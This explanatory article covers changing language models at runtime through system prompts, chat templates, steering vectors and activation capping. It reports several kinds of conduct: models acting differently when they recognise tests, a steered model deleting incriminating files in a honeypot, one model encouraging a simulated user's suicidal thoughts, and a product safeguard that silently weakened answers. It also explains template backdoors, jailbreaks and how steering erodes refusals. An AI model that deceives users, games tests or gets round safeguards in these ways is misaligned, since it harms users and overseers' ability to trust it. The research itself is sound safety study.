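# Changing AI models at runtime: safety uses, tampering, and how it could be detected

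## What is a runtime intervention, and where in the serving of a model can it be made?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Its predictions depend on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which the developer (the organisation that trains the model) sets during training and which normally stay fixed afterwards. To run the model, a host loads the weights onto its machines and runs software that uses them to turn a person's question into an answer. The runtime consists of that software, the hardware it runs on and the contents of its memory.

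A runtime intervention changes a model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. The simplest example is an extra instruction placed before the user's question. Other interventions change internal numbers that users never see. Developers use interventions to test models and make them more honest, but an intruder with the same access could use them for other purposes. What an intervention can do depends on where in the serving process it acts.

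### The path of a request

The deployer is the organisation that builds a chat assistant on top of a model. It usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's text. Changing the system prompt takes no technical skill. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model distributor Hugging Face, gives an example in which the system prompt asks for the style of a pirate and the model answers the user's question in pirate dialect. Users do not usually see the system prompt. Some developers publish theirs, but otherwise users can only infer its contents from the model's answers.

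Next, a small program called the chat template arranges the instructions and messages into a single text for the model to continue, with markers to show who is speaking. Hugging Face compares two models built from the same base, one that uses markers around each user message and one that uses a label for each speaker, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The same software can also supply the first words of the answer for the model to continue.

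Whoever controls the template can therefore add or rearrange text in every conversation. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates that an altered template can change a model's behaviour without any change to the weights. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, anyone can read the template on the model's web page, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* points out. However, someone using a hosted service cannot tell from this published copy whether the host runs the same template.

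*Inside vLLM*, by Gordic, describes the next steps in detail, following the code of an open-source serving engine as it stood in August 2025. The engine loads the weights when it starts up, before any request arrives. When the request comes in, the engine splits the text about shoes into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and puts the request in a queue. When the request's turn comes, each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through the model's layers in order. The intermediate numbers are called activations. GPT-2-XL, an old and small model, has 1,600 of them per token at each layer. The engine also keeps some intermediate results in memory and reuses them when a later request opens with the same text, so the state of a running model includes more than its weights. A host can alter these lists before the first layer, or the activations at any layer, without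 the user seeing the change.

The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software can change these scores before a token is picked. In Gordic's example, the deployer wants a one-word answer, "Positive" or "Negative", so the engine sets the score of every token that would lead to any other answer to minus infinity. At most, a user would notice that the answers follow a pattern. The engine then picks one token, a step called sampling, using settings that control how far the choice can stray from the top score. A programmer who calls the engine directly can choose those settings, but the user of a finished chat product often cannot, and can rarely infer them from one answer.

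The engine adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one, so an intervention on the activations can act hundreds of times during one reply. Finally, it turns the tokens back into words. If a stop phrase appears, the engine ends the answer just before it. Deployers may add filters that screen the finished text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, points out that users interact with a whole system, which includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model. Users can see that an answer was blocked, but they may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it.

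### Steering

Much of the research on runtime interventions concerns the activations. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, describe the basic operation, steering, as an alternative to retraining. At a chosen layer and token position, the software replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a direction associated with some trait, and α is a number that sets how hard to push.

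Suppose a model has only two activations per token, with h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Then h′ = h + αv = (1 + 3, 2 + 4) = (4, 6). The projection of h on v, which measures how far h extends in the direction of v, rises from 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 to 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2. It rises by exactly α because v has length 1. The part of h at right angles to v stays at 0.4, so the intervention changes nothing else at this layer. But the formula does not predict what later layers compute from the shifted activations, so it does not guarantee how the model will behave.

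*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a vector to a model's activations can change its output without changing its weights. Each vector is the activations for one short prompt minus those for another, such as "Love" minus "Hate". With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

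Honesty takes more care, because a single word will hardly capture it. The usual recipe is to collect activations from many pairs of examples that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible, and then subtract the averages:

v = (mean of h over honest examples) − (mean of h over dishonest examples)

Whatever the two sets share, such as topic or tone, largely cancels. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two system prompts, identical except for a closing instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers had the model answer under both prompts, averaged its activations over each answer and fitted a simple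 classifier to tell the two groups apart. They used the direction that best separated the groups as v, which was close to the plain difference of averages. They scaled v so that α = 1 moves the activations by the typical gap between an honest and a dishonest answer.

Anyone using an "honesty vector" should check which examples it was derived from. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes, rightly or wrongly. *Representation Tuning* (2024) derives its honesty vector from true and false factual prompts, which seems closer to truthfulness. The scenarios about admitting a mistake are closer to honesty. The two resulting vectors may not point in the same direction, even though both are called honesty vectors.

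All of this preparation can happen in advance. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) divides steering into generating candidate directions, selecting one and applying it, and only the last step has to happen while the model serves users. That step can also be conditional. Herbster and colleagues also tried rules that move a token's activations only when they fall on the dishonest side of a threshold. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced activation capping, which changes activations only when they fall outside a set range along one direction, to bring them back within it.

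### Where training ends and runtime begins

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, and the developer saves the result. A backdoor in the weights is a hidden behaviour that an adversary has trained into the model and that a particular trigger activates. Both kinds of change are present on every machine that loads the weights. A rough test to distinguish them from runtime interventions is to stop the server, load the same stored weights into clean software, and ask the same question with no added instructions. The effects of a system prompt, an altered template or a steering vector will be gone, but those of fine-tuning will remain. A backdoor will also remain, though it may stay dormant until its trigger appears.

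Anthropic has shaped its model Claude through both training and a system prompt. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values that was not in its system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the text had been part of training and then released the full document, which is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes itself as part of the training process. Deleting the system prompt would remove its instructions but not the effects of the constitution.

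The same aim can be pursued at runtime or through training. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, tested two ways to reduce lying. The first was a system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers, which is a runtime intervention. The second was a technique from Zou and colleagues that trains small add-on matrices until the model's activations shift towards honesty. This is training, although it starts from the same sort of contrast as a steering vector. Both methods raised honesty scores, but neither eliminated lying. *Representation Tuning* uses a single vector in both ways, first adding it at runtime and then fine-tuning it into the weights.

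Runtime changes can also be far more selective than training usually is. In one experiment, Herbster and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other and steered only one.

An edit to the weights in memory is hard to classify. A serving engine works from a copy of the weights held in the machine's memory, and someone able to write to that memory could change the weights without any training and without touching the stored file. This counts as a runtime intervention because it happens while the model runs and reloading the weights undoes it. But it also closely resembles fine-tuning, because it changes the weights themselves and can affect every request that uses them.

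Adding a steering vector in code and editing the weights in memory may be mathematically equivalent. Turner and colleagues call steering vectors "virtual bias terms", a bias being a constant that a layer adds to its output. Adding the same vector v at the same layer every time has the same effect as adding v to a set of stored constants. The memory edit counts as a runtime change because of where it is stored and how long it lasts. If someone saves the edited weights to disk and serves the model from that file, the edit is no longer a runtime change, even though no training took place.

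### What "dual use" means

In the steering formula, α can also be negative, which reverses the direction of the push. With α = −5, the toy case gives h′ = (−2, −2), and the projection falls from 2.2 to −2.8. *CtrlA* (2024), which applies an honesty vector in a system that looks up documents before answering, states that adding the vector promotes honesty and subtracting it reduces honesty. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model one way along a particular direction reinforces helpful and harmless behaviour, while pushing it the other way makes it more likely to identify as some other character. Siu and colleagues used the same five steering methods to reduce hallucination (the invention of facts), to reduce bias and to make models answer harmful requests. On the three small models they tested, the best methods increased harmfulness more reliably than any method reduced hallucination.

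Runtime interventions are dual-use because the same operation can be performed by different people, for different purposes, with different authority and with different people's knowledge. Inspecting the vector or the activations will not reveal these facts. Three hypothetical cases show how they can differ.

Suppose a host adds an honesty vector to an open-weight model and says so in its documentation. The host runs the machines and is entitled to configure them, users would probably welcome the purpose, and they can find out about the change. The vector might still work badly, but that is a separate question about its quality.

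Suppose the deployer of the assistant helping someone find shoes has secretly biased it towards a brand that pays for the favour. A sentence in the system prompt might be enough, as might a vector added to the activations, if the deployer has access to them. Such behaviour can be measured, and Siu and colleagues include "brand bias" in product recommendations among the traits they score. The deployer has every right to write its own system prompt, so it does not obviously lack the authority to do this, but the user doesn't know about the bias and it doesn't serve them. For its own products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, and it says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The commitment covers only system messages. A bias added to the activations would affect the shopper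 in the same way without breaching the wording of that commitment, though it would violate the spirit of the stated intention.

An intruder who edits the weights in memory has no authority to do so, and neither the host nor the users know about the edit. Most such edits would presumably be hostile, but an edit that made the model more honest would still be tampering. This is true even if the edit were equivalent to the host's disclosed vector, in which case the model's answers could be identical under either change. An employee of the host who has the password but changes the model without permission is also tampering, because having access to the runtime doesn't give someone the authority to change it.

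## How do developers use runtime interventions for safety?

Developers change their own models at runtime for two main safety purposes, controlling behaviour and testing. They may try to make a model more honest, for example, or stop it from gradually adopting a character that answers harmful requests. In testing, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so researchers have suppressed the signs of recognition in its activations and observed how its behaviour changed. Almost all of the published evidence comes from experiments rather than from products that people use.

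### Truthfulness and character traits

In an early example, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made a model more truthful by changing its activations while it wrote. They identified the attention heads, components in each layer that carry information from one token to another, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. They then shifted only those heads' activations. This raised the truthfulness score of a small model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They had to choose a shift strength that balanced truthfulness against helpfulness, a trade-off that recurs in later work.

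Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to character traits in *Persona Vectors*, a project with Anthropic researchers. Their method requires only a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model uses the description to write 40 questions and five pairs of system prompts, each pair with one prompt to elicit the trait and one to elicit its opposite. The researchers run the target model on the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the difference in average activations is the trait's vector. They built vectors for sycophancy, hallucination and malice in two small open-weight models.

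Researchers can use such a vector to monitor a model or to change it. To monitor the model, they compute the projection of its activations onto the vector (2.2 in the last section's toy example) without changing them. A detector that only reads activations is called a probe. To change the model, they add the vector to the activations or subtract it from them.

Subtracting a persona vector at runtime weakened the trait it represents, but also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Chen and colleagues got a better result by adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, and the trait stays weak after the vector is removed.

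### Honesty steering

Researchers disagree about whether steering beats simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that plain prompting worked better, and in an evaluation by Wang and colleagues, steering cut dishonesty by only about 15%. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of this weak performance to poor example pairs and the wrong choice of layer. They tried every layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers, and honesty peaked sharply around layer 26. On Qwen3.6-27B, the best layer was around 32 of 64, so developers apparently have to find the right layer for each model.

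They also compared three rules for applying the vector. The simplest adds it with the same strength to every token's activations. The "target" rule changes only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary, moving them to a fixed point on the honest side. The "mirror" rule reflects those same activations across the boundary, so the ones farther from it move farther.

The table gives the results for Llama. The middle column comes from the MASK honesty benchmark. The last column shows how often, on ordinary requests, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's, so 50% would mean no loss of quality.

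| Rule | Honesty score on MASK | Preferred on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% (by definition) |
| Same push everywhere | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Target | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | about 42% |

The target rule made the model most honest but also a much worse assistant. The activations for ordinary requests lay near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so the rule applied a large, unnecessary correction to them. The mirror rule scored about six points lower on honesty but kept most of the quality. It looks like the better choice for a product, although this depends on the model and the trait. On Qwen, the target rule did not have the same problem.

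The vector also worked in settings unlike the ones it came from. In a version of the party game *Among Us*, hidden impostors win by lying to their crewmates. When the researchers steered only the impostors, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% under the target rule and to 80% under the mirror rule. The researchers also steered a copy of Llama that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had made it misbehave broadly. Steering raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, higher than the original model's. Despite this gain in honesty, between 21% and 24% of its answers were still misaligned, meaning they went against what a developer would want, down from about 41%.

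Audits may be the best use for this kind of steering. AuditBench is a collection of models trained to have a hidden habit and to deny it. An automated investigator found the habit 42% to 44% of the time without steering, and 83% to 91% when it could use the honesty vector. A drop in the quality of ordinary answers matters little in an audit, because customers don't use those answers. Herbster and colleagues are about 90% confident that their two selective rules work very well for audits before release, but only about 40% confident that the method could run all the time in a product without fresh calibration.

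### Activation capping

Early training teaches a chat model to continue many kinds of text, and so to write as many kinds of characters. Later training teaches it to write as one of them, a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to find out where this Assistant character sits among the others and whether keeping a model close to it would prevent harm.

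The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. They prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, and asked each question with each prompt, which produced 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged how fully each answer was in character, and they averaged the activations over the answers that were. They collected another 1,200 answers from each model answering as itself.

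Next they looked for the directions along which the roles differed most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. The leading direction arranged the roles in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The ordinary Assistant lay almost at the edge, on the consultants' side. The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler subtraction:

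v = (mean of h over ordinary Assistant answers) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

The two directions are similar and worked about equally well in the experiments. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the leading direction in another model might separate the roles by something else.

They then studied how models move along this axis in conversation. They had other language models play the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

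A model further from the Assistant end of the axis was more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn. The correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, because distance along the axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, and only indirectly how dangerous the new character is. For example, a model playing an angel and a model playing a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

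Activation capping puts a floor under the projection on the axis. At each chosen layer, for every token, the software applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

where v has length 1 and τ is the floor. If the projection v·h is above τ, then v·h − τ is positive, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is below τ, the minimum is negative, and subtracting it adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

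In the toy model, h = (1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so the projection is 2.2. If τ = 3, that is 0.8 too low. The rule gives h + 0.8v = (1 + 0.48, 2 + 0.64) = (1.48, 2.64), which has a projection of 3. If the activations were (4, 6), the projection would be 7.2 and the rule would not change them. Ordinary steering with α = 5 would add (3, 4) in both cases, moving (1, 2) to (4, 6) and (4, 6) to (7, 10).

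To choose τ, the researchers projected 912,000 answers onto the axis, some from the ordinary Assistant and some in other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. The average Assistant answer also lies roughly there, which is lower than one would expect for a character at the edge of the range. A fair number of ordinary answers must therefore fall below the floor and get a small push too.

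Capping had to cover more than one layer to be useful. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71), all in the second half of each model. The researchers tested these settings on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Each jailbreak told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar requests that didn't assign a character.

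Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a score. Capping also reduced the harm in the conversation with the distressed user.

This is a good result for such a simple rule, but a 60% cut from that starting point would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor based on scores on these same tests, so the gain on new jailbreaks would probably be somewhat smaller. Every jailbreak in the set worked by changing the model's character, which is what the axis measures, so the result provides little evidence about attacks that leave the character alone.

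Lu and colleagues did all their calibration in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the search for the axis in 31 languages on Qwen3 32B. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, while the other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

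The thresholds transferred even worse. Yoo and colleagues took the English axis and the English floor at layers 46 to 53, and measured where the model's ordinary answers fell in each language. English answers lay above the floor, but answers in all 30 other languages lay below it, and those in languages with the least text on the web tended to lie furthest below. The appeal of capping is that it does nothing while a model behaves normally, but an English floor would change the model's normal behaviour in every other language they tested.

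Yoo and colleagues did not run the capping, so their study doesn't show whether the extra push would do harm. It might help, since models tend to be easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text. In a separate test, ordinary steering towards the Assistant cut harmful answers across nine languages from 51% to 23% at one strength, and at high strengths the English axis did about as well as each language's own. The direction therefore seems to carry over partly between languages, but the floor, τ, does not, so a host that wanted to cap a multilingual product would need to set τ separately for each language, and perhaps check the benchmarks in each one as well.

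### Testing a model that recognises tests

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model has recognised a test. These signs can appear in the model's text, as when it writes that a scenario seems designed to tempt it, or only in its activations. A probe can detect the recognition in the activations without affecting the answer, but it can't show whether the recognition affected the model's behaviour. Developers can show this by steering the activations against the recognition, though doing so risks disturbing something else in the model.

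Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing report released with that model, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate directions. People can label these features by looking at the text that activates them, and one of the ten was labeled "Fake or suspicious content". The other four vectors came from pairs of opposing sentences, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers steered against each vector at every token, about as hard as they could without turning the answers into nonsense.

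Researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypots, invented situations in which the model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. Without steering, the model remarked on being tested in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the vectors made the remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led the model to misbehave, usually in 5% of cases or fewer and at most in 8% to 9%. In one honeypot, the normal model refused to delete files that would have incriminated it. The steered model did its routine work and then deleted them, without writing anything about whether it should.

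To check whether almost any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the other features. Remarks about testing fell by less than when the other features were suppressed, and misbehaviour stayed at zero. This is decent evidence that the particular directions mattered, but it doesn't establish what they represent. If a vector mixes recognition of tests with something like ethical caution, suppressing it removes both. Anthropic thought such mixing unlikely because the sentence pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct, but could not rule it out.

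The effect also varied a lot between tests. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent at most. On a set about financial crimes, it stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot from the same model's training reacted more strongly than the final version, which suggests that the model had improved during training in ways unrelated to spotting tests. Even at its worst on the honeypots, the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them without steering.

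Anthropic then tested, without intervening on the model, whether the natural strength of four of the features predicted which of 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot would be bad. Among answers that didn't mention testing, it predicted this only weakly. The earlier experiment showed that steering these features can affect the model's behavior, but this result suggests that they explain only a small part of the ordinary variation in that behavior.

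A cleaner check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project like this, which trained models to act differently when under evaluation. Researchers can then see whether steering brings back the behaviour they trained the model to show outside tests. They can't make this comparison with a commercial model, because they don't already know how it behaves outside tests.

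Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the experiment with a different kind of control. The researchers used four vectors related to testing, along with control vectors made from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. They limited the steering strength to a tenth of the typical size of the activations, because the model's output became strange at roughly that point.

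Only the vector that contrasts a test with a conversation made much difference. It moderately raised misbehaviour in automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful system prompts or with users who wanted to misuse it. Blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Scores on two biology tests didn't change, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding what it could do.

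Anthropic offered two interpretations of the audit results, and the experiment cannot show which is correct. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse outside of tests than its test results suggest. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would do the same with a real one.

Steering also did not fully remove the model's recognition that it was being tested. The researchers looked for signs of this recognition in the blackmail test using an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. Steering almost eliminated remarks about testing from the model's text, but the oracle still found signs of recognition fairly often. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore comes from a model that rarely mentioned the test but often still recognised it.

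Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports both reading and steering the model's activations. The researchers read the activations and the text together and found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, but in seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company. Such a large gap is a reason to worry about the audits, though the coding sessions were probably much less dramatic than the audit scenarios. The researchers then steered an early version of the model against three vectors. Steering against each one moderately raised misbehaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below Opus 4.6's normal rate. No answer scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

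The June 2026 results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, used a push one-tenth as strong as before. One of the three vectors, which contrasts an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that does not, clearly reduced remarks about testing and raised misbehaviour. But irrelevant control vectors shifted misbehaviour by comparable or smaller amounts, so part of the increase may come from disturbing the model at all.

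The main result for Opus 4.6 used a vector that contrasts a test with a conversation. Anthropic also cites work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that this vector may make a model friendlier and more conversational, and reports that its own experiments were consistent with this. A friendlier model might comply with more harmful requests for reasons unrelated to tests.

In the June experiment, the model often identified the problem with a request in its written reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its final answer. That looks more like a loss of caution than a false belief that the situation was real. Together, the experiments suggest that suppressing these directions makes Claude models somewhat more compliant with harmful requests. There is little sign of hidden plans that the models held back only because they suspected a test.

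Models' awareness of being tested is becoming a more pressing issue. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it could largely tell tests from real use by looking at the model's activations. This awareness has had modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

### What is known about public products

None of the activation experiments above shows what happens in a product. Lu and colleagues worked on open-weight models in the laboratory, as did Herbster and colleagues, and Anthropic steered its models against evaluation awareness while testing them, not while serving them to customers.

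The system prompt is the clearest example of a runtime safety measure in a public product. When Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5, it found that some of the model's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that some aspects of child safety needed improvement. It largely dealt with these problems by changing the claude.ai system prompt, while it worked on a training fix for future models. An instruction is quick to add, but it protects only users of that service, because other deployers write their own system prompts.

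The best public evidence about steering vectors in a product comes from the same release. Willison (2026) quotes the original version of the Fable 5 system card, which described a safeguard against using the model to help build competing frontier models, for example by designing the systems that train them. When the safeguard detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. The card listed prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights, as methods for doing this. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

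This shows that a leading developer was ready to use steering vectors on the public without telling the people affected. The card doesn't establish whether any user received a steered answer, because it listed examples of methods without saying which one was running. Unlike the honesty steering and capping in the research above, which try to improve the answer, this safeguard was meant to make it worse.

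After an outcry, Anthropic announced within days of the launch that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as admitting, "We made the wrong tradeoff". In the revised version, a classifier looks for the restricted requests. Anthropic's own apps send these requests to a model from the company's Opus line and tell the user which model answered. Programmers who call the model directly get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have the Opus model answer instead.

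## Can a well-meant intervention weaken other safeguards?

A developer who steers a model towards a harmless goal, such as tidier formatting, can unknowingly make it easier to misuse. Several research groups measured this in 2026 and mostly found that an outsider with no access to the steering could get more harmful answers from the steered model than from the original. Some steering vectors had the opposite effect, which gave a clue to the cause.

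### Vectors for harmless aims

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors, neither from harmful requests, to fix ordinary problems a developer might have with a model. The compliance vector was meant to make the model refuse fewer innocent requests. To build it, they paired 100 harmless instructions with a refusal and with a helpful reply, and found the direction that separated the two. For the JSON vector, meant to reduce mistakes in a strict format that other programs can read, they compared the activations for 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON.

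Both vectors worked as intended on all three models tested, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. On Gemma-7B, the compliance vector reduced needless refusals from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised valid JSON output from 69% to 81%.

The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that a model answered. Without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised this rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B. The JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B, although formatting has no obvious connection to safety. The researchers also used an automated jailbreak tool that could only send messages and read the replies, like an ordinary user. It succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector.

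The measured size of these effects depends on which judge is used. On another set of harmful prompts, the unsteered Llama-3 refused 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to a different judge. With the compliance vector, the figures were 11% and 30%. Both judges found a drop, but they disagree too much about the starting point for the exact percentages to be reliable.

The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* adds that vectors for truthfulness and better reasoning, like those for other harmless aims, weakened safeguards. The truthfulness result is awkward because developers might add such a vector as a safety measure.

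Xiong and colleagues think much of the damage happens in the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will usually refuse, and one that begins to help will usually keep helping. When they compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each token, the differences were largest at the first few tokens and then settled down. This would explain why formatting matters, since an answer that opens with a curly bracket doesn't begin with an apology.

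### Damage that ordinary tests miss

A developer would presumably test a steered model before releasing it, but the usual tests may not find the problem. Goyal and Daumé separate three things that steering should leave alone:

- **General ability** covers fluency, knowledge and mathematics.
- **Control** covers behaviour closely related to the target. If the aim is to reduce needless refusals, the model should still refuse plainly harmful requests.
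- **Robustness** means that this related behaviour holds up under harder conditions, such as when someone uses a jailbreak.

Researchers tested five steering methods for reducing needless refusals on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Steering mostly preserved general ability and control. With the simplest method, a difference of averages, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with innocent but suspicious-sounding requests rose from 84% to 92%, while its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%. But when the researchers added published jailbreaks to the harmful requests, the safety score fell from 55% to 27%.

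Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. This happened even though the examples used to build the vectors included harmful requests paired with refusals, a sensible precaution meant to preserve those refusals. In most cases, a developer who tested this precaution with plainly harmful requests would have concluded that it had worked.

Steering models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory when the two conflict reduces one kind of hallucination, but Goyal and Daumé found that it had a similar side effect. The steered models still answered well from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant or misleading text in a document more easily led them into error.

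### Overlap with the refusal direction

The leading explanation is that a vector for some other trait may happen to point partly against the model's refusal direction, so adding it also weakens refusal. Following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, researchers estimate the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

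Suppose a model has two activations per token, its refusal direction is r = (1, 0), and it refuses whenever the projection on r is above 0.5. A harmful request produces h = (1, 2). The projection is 1, so the model refuses. A developer adds v = (−0.6, 0.8) to the activations to strengthen a trait that the second number represents. The activations become (0.4, 2.8). The trait has risen by 0.8, as intended, but the projection on r has fallen to 0.4, so the model answers the harmful request.

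The obvious repair is to remove the part of v that lies along r before using it:

v′ = v − (v·r)r = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Adding v′ to h gives (1, 2.8). The trait rises by the same 0.8, and the model still refuses.

The toy model also shows why a steered model may pass a plain test and fail under a jailbreak. If we halve the original push to (−0.3, 0.4), the harmful request ends up with a projection of 0.7, and the model refuses it. If a jailbreak disguises the same request so that its projection starts at 0.7 instead of 1, the unsteered model would still refuse it. But steering lowers the projection to 0.4, and the model complies, because steering has reduced a safety margin that only mattered under attack. Goyal and Daumé found something like this in Qwen-7B, where the activations for jailbroken requests lay much closer to those for harmless requests.

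In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They used vectors for traits with no stated connection to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They added and subtracted each vector at several strengths and measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, plain and with two simple jailbreaks.

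Depending on the vector, the rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Most shifts on plain requests were under 15 points, but on Qwen 14B, the self-awareness vector raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to misuse, as one might expect from making them more eager to please. But a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed partly along the refusal direction, made them harder to jailbreak. This was hardly an improvement, because the vector also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

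A vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide to its effect on jailbreaks. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast the attack success rate changed with steering strength, and compared this with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. In the five models with at least 7 billion weights, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained 2%. These figures are for the jailbreak that showed the pattern most clearly, so they probably overstate the relationship for jailbreaks in general.

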